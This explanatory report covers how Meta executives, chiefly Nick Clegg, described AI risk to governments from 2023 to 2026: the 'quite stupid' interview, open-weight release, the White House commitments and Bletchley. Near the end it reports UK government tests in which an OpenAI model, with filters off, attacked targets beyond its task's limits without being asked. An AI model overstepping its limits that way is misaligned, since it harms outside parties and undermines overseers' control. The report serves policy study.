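# How Meta's policy executives described AI risk to governments and summits, 2023–2026

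## Who spoke for Meta to governments, and what the dispute was about

Meta Platforms, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops general-purpose AI models. In 2023 governments began to ask Meta and similar companies how dangerous these models were and later ones might become. Most of Meta's answers came from its global affairs office, which handles public policy and government relations. Its members gave interviews, attended international summits, made written submissions and testified to parliaments. Their best-known remark came in July 2023, when Nick Clegg called the models of the day "quite stupid". By November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, was writing that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) was "arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

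Clegg and Wang had very different kinds of jobs, which matters for understanding what Meta told governments.

### The policy executives

Clegg is a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats and was the country's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in October 2018. In February 2022 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, made him president of global affairs. The Independent reported at the time that Clegg would answer directly to Zuckerberg and lead on all policy matters, including the company's dealings with governments. Kroet (2025), in *Nick Clegg to step down as Meta's global affairs chief*, recalled that the promotion also meant Zuckerberg would be less involved in policy. Clegg therefore had an explicit mandate to tell ministers and broadcasters what Meta thought about AI. But he had no research background, so the accuracy of his claims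 about what a model could do depended on his briefings.

Joel Kaplan, the American Republican who succeeded Clegg, had been deputy chief of staff for policy in George W. Bush's White House. He joined Facebook in 2011 as vice president of US public policy, and eNCA's *Nick Clegg leaves Meta global policy team* describes him as second in command of the global policy team by the time Clegg left. Both men were close to the top of the company well before AI became their subject. Fortune (2022) reported that on the evening of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Zuckerberg, Clegg, Kaplan and chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg decided on a call to suspend Donald Trump's account for 24 hours.

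The handover from Clegg to Kaplan has no single date. Clegg announced his departure on 2 January 2025, in a post that LBC's *Clegg leaves Meta role as Republican promoted ahead of Trump presidency* (2025) reproduced, and said he would stay for some months to hand over. By early February Kaplan was speaking as policy chief in Brussels, where he called the EU's draft code of practice for AI companies "unworkable", as Kroet reported in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*. Kevin Martin took over Kaplan's old post as vice president for global policy. Kroet thought the choice of Kaplan could be read as a bid to get closer to the incoming Trump administration. That is plausible, though Clegg said only that it was the right time to move on. Kaplan still held the job in November 2026, under the title of chief global affairs officer.

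Rob Sherman ranked below both. He is vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, and joined the company in 2012 from Covington & Burling, where he was a lawyer advising technology and media companies. ITIF's *Rob Sherman*, a profile by a Washington think tank, credits him with work on the responsible development of new technologies, including AI, both inside the company and in public policy. AEI (2025), another think tank, listed him under the same title in May 2025, so his position did not change when Clegg left. His background in privacy law and product rules suits him to answering detailed questions from a committee.

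### Zuckerberg, LeCun and Wang

Three people outside the policy staff also shaped what Meta said publicly about AI. Zuckerberg could overrule everyone. Yann LeCun, the company's most famous scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He joined Facebook in 2013, ran its research laboratory FAIR for five years and was chief AI scientist for the next seven. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

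Wang joined Meta in June 2025 from Scale AI, a data-labelling company he had founded in 2016. Zuckerberg made him Meta's first chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the memo announcing the change, which Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". For about six months, Meta had a chief AI officer leading its work on superintelligence and a chief AI scientist, LeCun, who thought the company was taking the wrong approach. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* (2025) reported that LeCun had lost influence after Wang's arrival and regarded the company's new focus on large language models as a dead end.

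The distinction between Meta's scientists and its spokesmen was not always clear to governments. LeCun attended the first international AI summit with Clegg in 2023 and was photographed at the French one in February 2025. His remarks are good evidence of what Meta's leading scientist believed, but they are evidence of the company's position only where Zuckerberg or a policy executive took them up. Reporters often didn't check whether one of them had.

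### What people were afraid of

Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently ends human control over the future. People who take it seriously tend to describe two routes. One is misuse, where somebody uses a capable model to do something catastrophic, such as building a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

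Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term refers to different models as the technology improves, which causes a good deal of confusion. Someone who calls today's models weak and someone who warns about the models of ten years from now can both be right. Listing a 2023 chatbot's mistakes therefore does not rebut a warning about future systems. A rebuttal would have to address how fast the models are improving, how much warning governments would get, and whether they could still prepare after that warning.

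Another dispute was about where governments should put their effort. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the first summit and described three camps in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. One camp saw existential risk looming. Another, in which he counted Meta, was optimistic. He placed himself in a third, between the two, which expected a series of separate and manageable security problems. He thought even the wildest optimist would concede that somebody should monitor existential risk, so the real disagreement was over how to divide finite attention. He compared this to cybersecurity, where a decade or two earlier governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11" that never arrived and had neglected the ordinary software flaws that later allowed data theft on an industrial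 scale.

That history is a fair warning about hype, but it works as an argument about AI only if the catastrophic risks stay as hypothetical as the cyber ones did, which the other side disputes.

### Why giving models away raises the stakes

Meta distributed its models differently from its main rivals. OpenAI, for example, kept its leading models on its own servers and let customers send requests to them. Meta became the best-known American advocate of open-weight models, which it usually calls "open source". Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of these models (the numbers that make them up). In February 2023 Meta released a large language model, LLaMA. Axios' *Meta to AI skeptics* (2023) described its licence as open source, though the terms allowed only research use. Axios interpreted the approach as a bet that openness would help Meta compete with Google and Microsoft,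 and added that some experts feared it could pose security risks.

The security worry is that developers cannot control a model after releasing its weights. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, ban a user, fix a fault overnight or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this once the weights are on other people's machines. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Even if the developer did careful red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, officials can learn little from those tests about a copy that somebody has since altered.

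Suppose a government concludes that the next generation of models could give real help to someone making biological weapons, and requires developers to be able to prevent it. A company that hosts its model can comply, though doing so takes money and time. A company that publishes its weights may be able to comply only by not publishing them. Loss of control raises a similar problem, because nobody can switch off copies running on thousands of computers. If the government instead concludes that present models are too weak to cause either kind of harm, open release looks nearly free of danger, and researchers and smaller firms can benefit from it at little risk.

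This is why Meta cared so much about how officials rated current systems. It is also why the company was interested in the difference between use-level regulation, which restricts what people do with AI, and model-level regulation, which governs how developers build, test and release models. Model-level rules can end open release, which use-level rules don't affect.

None of this makes Meta's claims false. Its rivals had interests too, and Martin noted a suspicion that the established companies wanted regulation because it would keep newcomers out. In June 2023, Clegg said people were understandably concerned about the risks and that "the best way to respond to those concerns is with openness". His statement accompanied a set of documents on how Meta's products recommend content, so he was not yet responding to fears about biological weapons. Meta's stake also changed over time. The Decoder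 reported in late 2025 that the company had moved towards more closed, product-driven development.

### Spring 2023

The argument about extinction reached governments within a few months. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of the next generation of models. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a signed statement of 22 words, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

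This time the industry's leaders signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Two of the three 2018 Turing laureates, Hinton and Bengio, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

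No senior Meta executive signed the statement at its launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the companies whose executives had signed and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun, the third laureate, had not signed either. The list stayed open to new names, and a 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes one Meta AI research scientist and no Meta executive among its more prominent signatories.

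The absence of signatures from Meta is harder to interpret. Mobile World Live treated it as support for a recent message "coming from the company" that fears about AI might be overblown, but that message was a tweet by one Meta scientist, LeCun. He had written that AI researchers mostly responded to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming". The organisers did not state whether they had asked anyone at Meta to sign.

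Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that such a brief text suited the laboratories well because it promoted the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. He also repeated the common criticism that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as propaganda and bias. Someone at Meta could have declined to sign for that reason and still believed the long-term risk was real.

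The British government took up the warning at once. On 7 June 2023 it announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn, to consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems". *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government's announcement, cited the experts who had warned the previous week that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. It also said that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of "the three most advanced frontier AI labs", OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom had just signed the extinction statement. The release carried supportive quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and a Microsoft vice president, but none from anyone at Meta. The technology secretary had held a round table with other AI leaders, whom the government did not name, so Meta may well have had a hearing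 somewhere. But the summit's agenda took shape around frontier AI, a category in which the hosts had not placed Meta, and around a warning that Meta's leaders had not signed.

Axios judged at the end of June that Meta was escaping regulators' attention while OpenAI, Microsoft and Google drew most of it.

### The summits

Sunak's meeting became the first of a series:

| Summit | Date | Place | Host |
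|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India |
| AI Impact Summit | February 2026 | New Delhi | India |

At Bletchley, 28 governments signed a declaration, and a smaller group of western governments reached a further agreement with the large American companies. Martin found both rather thin on detail and thought "conference" a better word than "summit", since nobody there was going to negotiate a legally binding text. Companies at such meetings could offer only voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that no law enforces. The hosts were ambivalent about how alarmed to be. A week before Bletchley, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology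 in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which was about the duty to understand and address AI's risks. Only the first summit had the word "safety" in its title.

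## Nick Clegg calls current models "quite stupid", July 2023

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to its February language model. Businesses as well as researchers could now use the model for free, and Microsoft, Meta's partner in the release, offered it on its own platforms. The next morning Clegg defended the release on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's breakfast news programme.

### The interview

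The longest extracts appeared in a Press Association report published by LBC, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023), and in Taylor's Fortune article, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'* (2023). The wording differs slightly between the two, but the substance is the same.

Clegg said the hype had "somewhat run ahead of the technology". Many of the existential warnings, he said, "relate to models that don't currently exist", by which he meant super-intelligent, super-powerful AI that develops autonomy and agency and can "think for itself and reproduce itself". He said the models Meta was open-sourcing were "far, far, far short of that" and that "in many ways they're quite stupid".

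Clegg's "quite stupid" remark referred to the models Meta was giving away, not to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. His explanation, though, would fit any language model. He called Meta's models "vast textual databases" that act like "great gigantic auto-fill tools", guessing the next word in response to a prompt, with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

He also argued that Llama 2 in particular could be trusted. He said Meta had 350 people "stress-testing" the models over several months, and he asserted "without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's models were safer than any other open-sourced language models.

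Both reasons are weaker than they sound. The number of testers measures effort, and the published extracts don't include what those 350 people found or what Meta fixed. The safety comparison covered only other open models, and the safest of those could still be unsafe. LBC left out that qualification and reported that Clegg had claimed Llama 2 was safer than any other large language model available on the internet, which would include GPT-4, but the quoted words don't support that claim.

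### Wendy Hall's comparison with a nuclear bomb

The interviewer's strongest challenge drew on comments by Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton and co-chair of the government's AI Review. Hall told the BBC she worried about how to regulate open-source models, and asked whether the industry would work with governments or expect people to trust it to regulate itself. She said releasing the models was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, carries the full BBC report by Kleinman and Gerken.

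Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He said Llama 2 could not generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon". He "strongly agreed" that governments needed to regulate AI, but he denied that companies stood at "a T-junction" where they could choose whether open models would exist, because other developers were already releasing them all the time. He said the only remaining question was how to release them responsibly.

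Hall's bomb-template analogy fit Llama 2 poorly. Most would-be bomb-makers lack fissile material, which no template supplies, and she gave no evidence in her published remarks that the model would help anyone build any weapon. Her question about how to regulate copies that the developer no longer controls was much better. Clegg agreed that AI needed regulating but did not answer her question.

His reply about biological weapons also used the wrong test. A model is dangerous if it makes it noticeably easier for someone to build a weapon, even if it can't "build" one itself. The worry about misuse concerns knowledge and instructions, which come as text, so a model's inability to draw doesn't address it.

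The T-junction reply is the better one. If people can already download equally capable models, one more adds little danger. Kleinman and Gerken made a similar point, that Meta had in some ways been forced into the open release because the first Llama had leaked online within a week of its launch. But the leaked model was Meta's own. The reply also assumes that Llama 2 was no more useful to a wrongdoer than the models already available, while Meta was promoting it as an advance. Zuckerberg said that opening it would "unlock more progress", and Neowin's *Generative AI labelled 'quite stupid' by Meta's Nick Clegg* (2023) relayed the company's statement that it had trained Llama 2 on 40% more content than Llama 1. A model can be better for developers without being better for criminals, but Clegg's reply gave no sign that anyone had checked whether this was true of Llama 2.

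### How the headlines widened the remark

News coverage soon applied the remark to more than Llama 2. Kleinman and Gerken opened their report with "Current Artificial Intelligence (AI) models". Business Insider's *Meta executive Nick Clegg calls AI language models 'quite stupid'* (2023) limited the remark to language models, but Neowin's headline used "Generative AI", which includes image generators. An article on Nordot, a news-sharing platform, reported that Clegg insisted "Artificial Intelligence" itself was quite stupid, and a photo caption in Taylor's article did much the same.

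Firstpost's *'Current AI Models are very stupid'* puts quotation marks around a phrase that appears in none of the fuller reports. The phrase is also harsher than "quite stupid", which in British usage usually means "fairly stupid". In November, when Clegg was comparing the alarm about AI to earlier moral panics, Fortune (2023) reported that his July remark had been about models like ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

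Clegg's auto-fill explanation invited this wider reading, and the following January he applied it to the whole field in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (Clegg, 2024), a post written after the Davos meeting of business and political leaders. He described "today's AI tools" as pattern recognition systems with "a gigantic autocomplete capacity" that don't come close to superintelligence.

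Officials should have given Clegg's remark more weight as a claim about Llama 2 than as a claim about current models in general. He could draw on Meta's own tests of Llama 2, but he had no such basis for judging GPT-4, because OpenAI kept that model private. An official who saw only the headlines would have mistaken a company's defence of its new product for an assessment of the most advanced models.

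### The argument

A radio interview leaves little room for reasoning. Clegg had more space in an article for the Financial Times that summer, which Social Media Today, a trade site, quoted at length. There he distinguished between today's chatbots and "supersized frontier models" that might in theory reach superintelligence. "We're still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop," he wrote. Put together, the article and the interview give an argument of this form:

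1. The models Meta is releasing are weak. They predict text and have no aims of their own.
2. Warnings about extinction concern much stronger models, which nobody has built.
3. There is time to develop safeguards before anyone builds them.
4. Publishing models helps with safety, because outsiders find faults that a company's own staff would miss or take much longer to find.
5. So open release is safe for now, and alarm about extinction is premature.

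It is hard to dispute that Llama 2 was too weak to end civilisation, but Clegg's explanation of why it was weak doesn't hold up. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a language model predicts text well, and the result can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training material, so it is not a database of text. The model does produce its answer by predicting what comes next, but that doesn't tell us how good the answer can get. To predict the next line of a working computer program reliably, a model has to capture a good deal about how programs work. The auto-fill description would apply equally to a much more capable model built the same way, so it can't explain why Llama 2 was harmless.

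The claim that the warnings concern later models is also true, but it does not refute them. Clegg's description of the danger was incomplete. Autonomy, agency and self-reproduction relate to the risk of losing control of a model. A model could help someone make a pathogen without having any of them, and Clegg addressed that risk only when Hall brought it up.

Clegg's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that there is time. In the article he accepted that if the more dramatic advances "become more plausible, they may necessitate a different response", as National Technology News' *Openness around AI is 'the way forward'* also reported. He added that "there's time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop". In the published extracts he did not say how much time there was, what test result would trigger the different response, or who would decide. Without those details,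 a government can't tell when a different response is needed.

His evidence for the benefits of openness was a Meta chatbot called BlenderBot. Outside researchers found that they could trick BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and BlenderBot 3 was more resistant as a result. This supports his statement that released weights get more scrutiny, but anyone who had already downloaded BlenderBot 2 still had the faulty version.

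#### The best case for release

Clegg's position can be argued more strongly than he argued it on the radio. Nobody can recall a released model, but that is a problem only if the model turns out to be dangerous. While models are weak, a company can publish them, watch what people do with them, and learn how they fail when failures do little harm. Once tests show real danger, it can stop releasing them. Until then, universities and small firms get tools that they couldn't build themselves, and Clegg thought it unsustainable to leave "foundational technology in the hands of just a few large corporations". Meta also had a record of sharing its work with researchers. In his June post, *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (Clegg, 2023), he counted more than 1,000 AI models, libraries and data sets that the company had released to them over a decade.

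Other defenders of openness made arguments that did not depend on the models being weak. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the machine-learning group fast.ai, argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people inside the companies will have enormous advantages over everyone else, who will get only a narrow, supervised service. It adds that determined wrongdoers will get full access anyway, by training their own models or by obtaining existing ones through blackmail or bribery.

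Unlike Clegg's argument, this one still applies as models improve. But the essay also grants that the only way to guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse is to deny people direct access to it. On that view, no number of stress-testers could have made Llama 2 safe in the sense Clegg suggested. The point about theft is also weaker than it looks. Bribing an employee or training a large model takes money and skill, while downloading a published one takes only an internet connection, so closed weights still keep out most people who would do harm on a whim or a small budget.

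#### Why Llama 2 does not settle the matter

The main objection to Clegg is that a true statement about Llama 2 gives no information about Llama 3 or Llama 5. Each new model needs its own assessment, because it is meant to be more capable than the last, and the earlier model's harmlessness is poor evidence that the new one is safe. The policy of releasing now and stopping later works only if the company notices the danger before it publishes the first dangerous model, because it can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

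Meta's stated aims made this more pressing. In his January 2024 post, Clegg wrote that the company's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". That is a plan to keep publishing models as they become more capable. He allowed that it was sometimes appropriate to keep "some proprietary models" closed, and "responsibly" could cover a decision not to release. But he gave no criterion for either, and he called openness "the best antidote to the fears surrounding AI".

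In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued that developers should open a model only when they had credible evidence that they could mitigate its risks. Llama 2 might well have passed such a test, but Meta would have had to pass it again for each later model. Under Clegg's approach, Meta could keep releasing models until somebody showed a reason to stop.

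### The White House commitments two days later

*White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists Clegg among the executives who met President Biden in Washington on Friday 21 July, along with Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads or senior officers of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Inflection and Microsoft. The seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments.

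The most relevant one concerned red-teaming. The White House, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), set out the risks to which the companies would give "significant attention" in their tests:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the ways a system can "lower barriers to entry" for developing or using weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
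- the effects of giving models tools, up to the control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

On Wednesday Clegg had cited AI that can "reproduce itself" as an example of something that didn't exist. On Friday Meta, represented by Clegg, promised to test its models for that ability. The standard on weapons had also changed, from whether a model could build one to whether it made building one easier.

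Meta could consistently hold that its current model was harmless and that a future one needed testing for catastrophic risks, because the promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Llama 2 fell outside them if Clegg's own description of it was right. But that future was close, since the promises would apply to the next model to beat GPT-4, far below the level of capability at which the Financial Times article had placed the danger. The companies evidently thought it worth checking whether such a model could help someone make a weapon.

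The commitments did not stop open release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet issued the same day, recorded the companies' agreement to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta could comply by considering the risks and then publishing the weights. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement that Meta's leaders had not signed, still praised all seven companies in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* (2023), singling out the tests for biological, cyber and self-replication dangers.

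### What Meta did about them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. (The lead author is Jennifer Wang of Brown University, not Meta's Alexandr Wang.) The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the White House text. One indicator was whether a company did internal red-teaming, and another was whether its red-teaming covered all the listed risks. They then looked for evidence in what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

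Meta scored 66.7%, or 20 indicators out of 30. That tied it with Amazon for fifth place:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |

Meta earned points for internal and external red-teaming, for sharing information with other companies and for publishing safety evaluations. It got none for red-teaming the full list of risks, which only OpenAI and Anthropic did. It also got none for reporting the adversarial tests it had used to decide whether a model was fit to deploy, or for sharing non-public information with the government. Meta's public documents therefore did not show that it had kept the promises that dealt most directly with catastrophic risk.

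A zero doesn't prove that Meta did nothing, though, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. Some points also took little or no work to get. Every company got one for joining the same government consortium, and many got full marks on watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta and ten other companies got zero on protecting model weights. Meta's score is hard to interpret because it publishes its weights, although it does have to guard them until then.

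The commitments may also not have covered the Meta model that the researchers scored. They scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, which fits the wording the White House adopted in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. That version covered any model stronger than the company's own previous best. Meta had signed the July version, which covered only models stronger than every model then on the market. If only the July wording bound Meta, it could have improved on Llama 2 several times before it had to test a model. The paper treats the flagship models as covered, which seems closer to the spirit of the commitments, but a company lawyer could argue otherwise.

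### How the claim has aged

Clegg's claim was about the models of July 2023, and nothing since has made Llama 2 dangerous. However, the impression that there was plenty of time is now dated.

METR, an American research group that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months before the interview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and cautioned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that point. Time horizons therefore rose more than 250-fold in about three years. The tasks are largely software work, so the figures don't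 show that a model could do other kinds of work that take a person 16 hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested something closer to the autonomy that Clegg said was missing. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the institute's trials of the OpenAI model before release, with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside the limits of its task without being asked, by compromising software they depended on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

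These systems still produce output by predicting the next piece of text, so Clegg's auto-fill description fits them about as well as it fitted Llama 2. But by the time of those tests, a minister could have learned nothing useful from it about what the models could do. Both systems belong to companies that keep their weights private, so the results don't show that Meta was wrong to publish Llama 2, or even that today's open-weight models can do the same. The results do show roughly how long the period Clegg was relying on lasted. About three years after he told listeners that the warnings concerned models that didn't exist, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence was on its way.

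## Clegg at the Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Clegg and LeCun attended for Meta. In the days before, Clegg argued in public that governments were worrying too much about distant dangers. On the second day, Meta joined an agreement to work with governments on testing the next generation of models for dangerous capabilities.

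### What Clegg said before the summit

At an event in London shortly before the summit, Clegg recalled the "moral panic about video games" of the 1980s and said there had been others about "radio, the bicycle, the internet". Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, relayed these remarks from a report in the Times. Clegg also described a "Dutch auction" of AI risks, in which critics tried to outdo each other's outlandish theories. He said people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would leave no truck drivers by then, but the United States had a shortage of them.

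*AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (Forrest, 2023) quoted Clegg as saying that new technologies often produce "excessive zeal amongst the advocates and excessive pessimism amongst the critics". DailyAI (2023), a small news site, reported him saying in the same days that if people worry a lot about something remote, "you spend less time worrying about stuff right here in front of you". He also warned governments against putting "the cart before the horse" by creating "hand-waving new institutions" and restrictions "before the technology's even emerged".

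On 31 October, Clegg posted on X that he was looking forward to the summit and hoped delegates would work as much as possible on "current problems". His example was "the transparency and detectability of AI-generated content", meaning whether people or software can tell that a machine made a picture or recording. Labels and hidden watermarks are the usual ways to make this possible.

The next morning Clegg was back on *Today*, the radio programme where he had called Meta's models "quite stupid". LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023) carries the Press Association's account. He called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour", but did not want "proximate challenges" to be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions". He thought it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to micromanage the technology "through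 the statute book". He also wanted industry and governments to cooperate "right now" on generative AI's role in the next year's elections.

Clegg sounded quite different on the two occasions. In Fortune he compared fear of AI to fear of the bicycle, while LBC's headline reported his warning that AI could interfere with elections. Oliver Dowden, who now held Clegg's old job of deputy prime minister, told the BBC that "Nick is absolutely right to highlight that". He said elections were on that day's agenda, but that governments also had to be "mindful of the longer-term risks".

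### Three separate claims

Clegg made three distinct claims: that fears about AI are exaggerated, that governments have limited attention and risk focusing it on remote dangers, and that it is too early to regulate the technology itself.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief who attended the first day, agreed with the claim about attention but did not call for waiting. In his Blavatnik School of Government essay, he argued that AI systems should be secure by design and that whoever makes or runs an insecure one should be liable for it. Someone else might think the risk of extinction is real but believe that nobody yet knows how to write a useful law against it. Clegg himself thought some worries about AI were justified, since he was asking governments to prepare for its use in elections.

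So each claim needs its own evidence. The historical examples support only the claim about exaggeration.

### The comparison with earlier panics

Clegg's analogy implies that the present alarm about AI is probably wrong, because people have often panicked needlessly about new technologies. The argument has some merit. A minister who had acted on every past scare would have wasted a lot of effort, and the people behind a scare usually think theirs is the exception.

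Clegg's examples were all false alarms, such as the criticism of the bicycle. He didn't mention leaded petrol or asbestos, whose critics were right, so his list couldn't help a minister judge how often such warnings are false.

The internet fits awkwardly on Clegg's list of panics. Martin thought governments and industry should have held a conversation like Bletchley about the internet a generation earlier, and that people suffer cyberattacks and other online harms every day because they didn't. He cited Vinton Cerf, who co-wrote one of the network's key protocols and later admitted that its builders had not expected people to abuse it deliberately. Clegg may have had some other internet panic in mind. But Martin also took his example of too much fear from the internet, the "Cyber 9/11" that never came, so its history supports either side.

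Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the opposing case in speeches and interviews before the summit. In Martin's summary, Russell argued that humans have for the first time deliberately set out to make something cleverer than themselves, that they look likely to succeed, and that this creates risks up to human extinction. If he is right, the bicycle is no guide to the risks of AI, because a bicycle could never be cleverer than people.

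This is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. Russell's argument also requires that success be likely and that the resulting system be hard to control. Martin reported that other experts disagreed, including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who pointed to the limits that energy and water supplies place on this sort of risk. Those limits could delay a very capable system without ruling one out.

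Another difference is that the warnings about video games came mostly from people who didn't design them, whereas the heads of several leading AI laboratories had signed the extinction statement in May. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, suggested a commercial motive, telling the Australian Financial Review that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to have to compete with open-source models. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, so Ng's explanation may apply to some companies but not to him.

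The truck-driver forecast is the best of Clegg's examples because it was a prediction about AI and it failed. It shows that confident people have expected too much from AI too soon. But forecasters have also underestimated AI. At the summit, the chair of a session on unpredictable advances reported that the leading systems could already do far more than many had predicted a few years before. If forecasters make large errors in both directions, governments should be more uncertain about AI, but not necessarily less worried.

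### What the delegates discussed

Clegg's point about attention could hold even if the fears aren't silly, but only if the summit neglected present problems and time spent on one kind of risk reduces the time for another.

The hosts had chosen a narrow subject. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations beforehand, officials described the event as predominantly about the risks of frontier AI. People at those consultations had also raised deepfakes, fraud, bias and jobs. The first day then had eight roundtables, four of them about kinds of risk. The chairs published their conclusions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023):

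| Subject | Chair | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | GPT-4 and similar models make cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers, and the risk will grow |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Future systems will very probably keep surprising people, including their makers |
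| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but the evidence can't rule it out for future ones |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Existing systems threaten democracy, human rights and equality |

The UK government published the chairs' notes without the evidence behind them and stressed that they were not its policy, but they allow a rough check on Clegg's worry. One roundtable was about losing control of AI, and another covered crime, elections and inequality. On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session on topics including disinformation and deepfakes in elections. According to the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) notes for that day, participants thought the subject needed rapid action by governments and industry together, which was almost word for word what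 Clegg had asked for on the radio.

Clegg has a better case on the summit's results. The summit commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Bengio, and produced a plan for testing frontier models, but it produced nothing comparable on elections. Participants discussed present harms, but the money and staff went to frontier risks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists election interference among matters for future sessions and reports that participants judged misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability to be "particularly pressing".

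That may have been reasonable for a meeting about frontier AI, since governments could also deal with disinformation and election integrity elsewhere. The G7 had already committed itself to work on both, and Britain's new institute for testing models was also going to study bias and misinformation. Participants agreed that tackling frontier risks and present ones was "not mutually exclusive".

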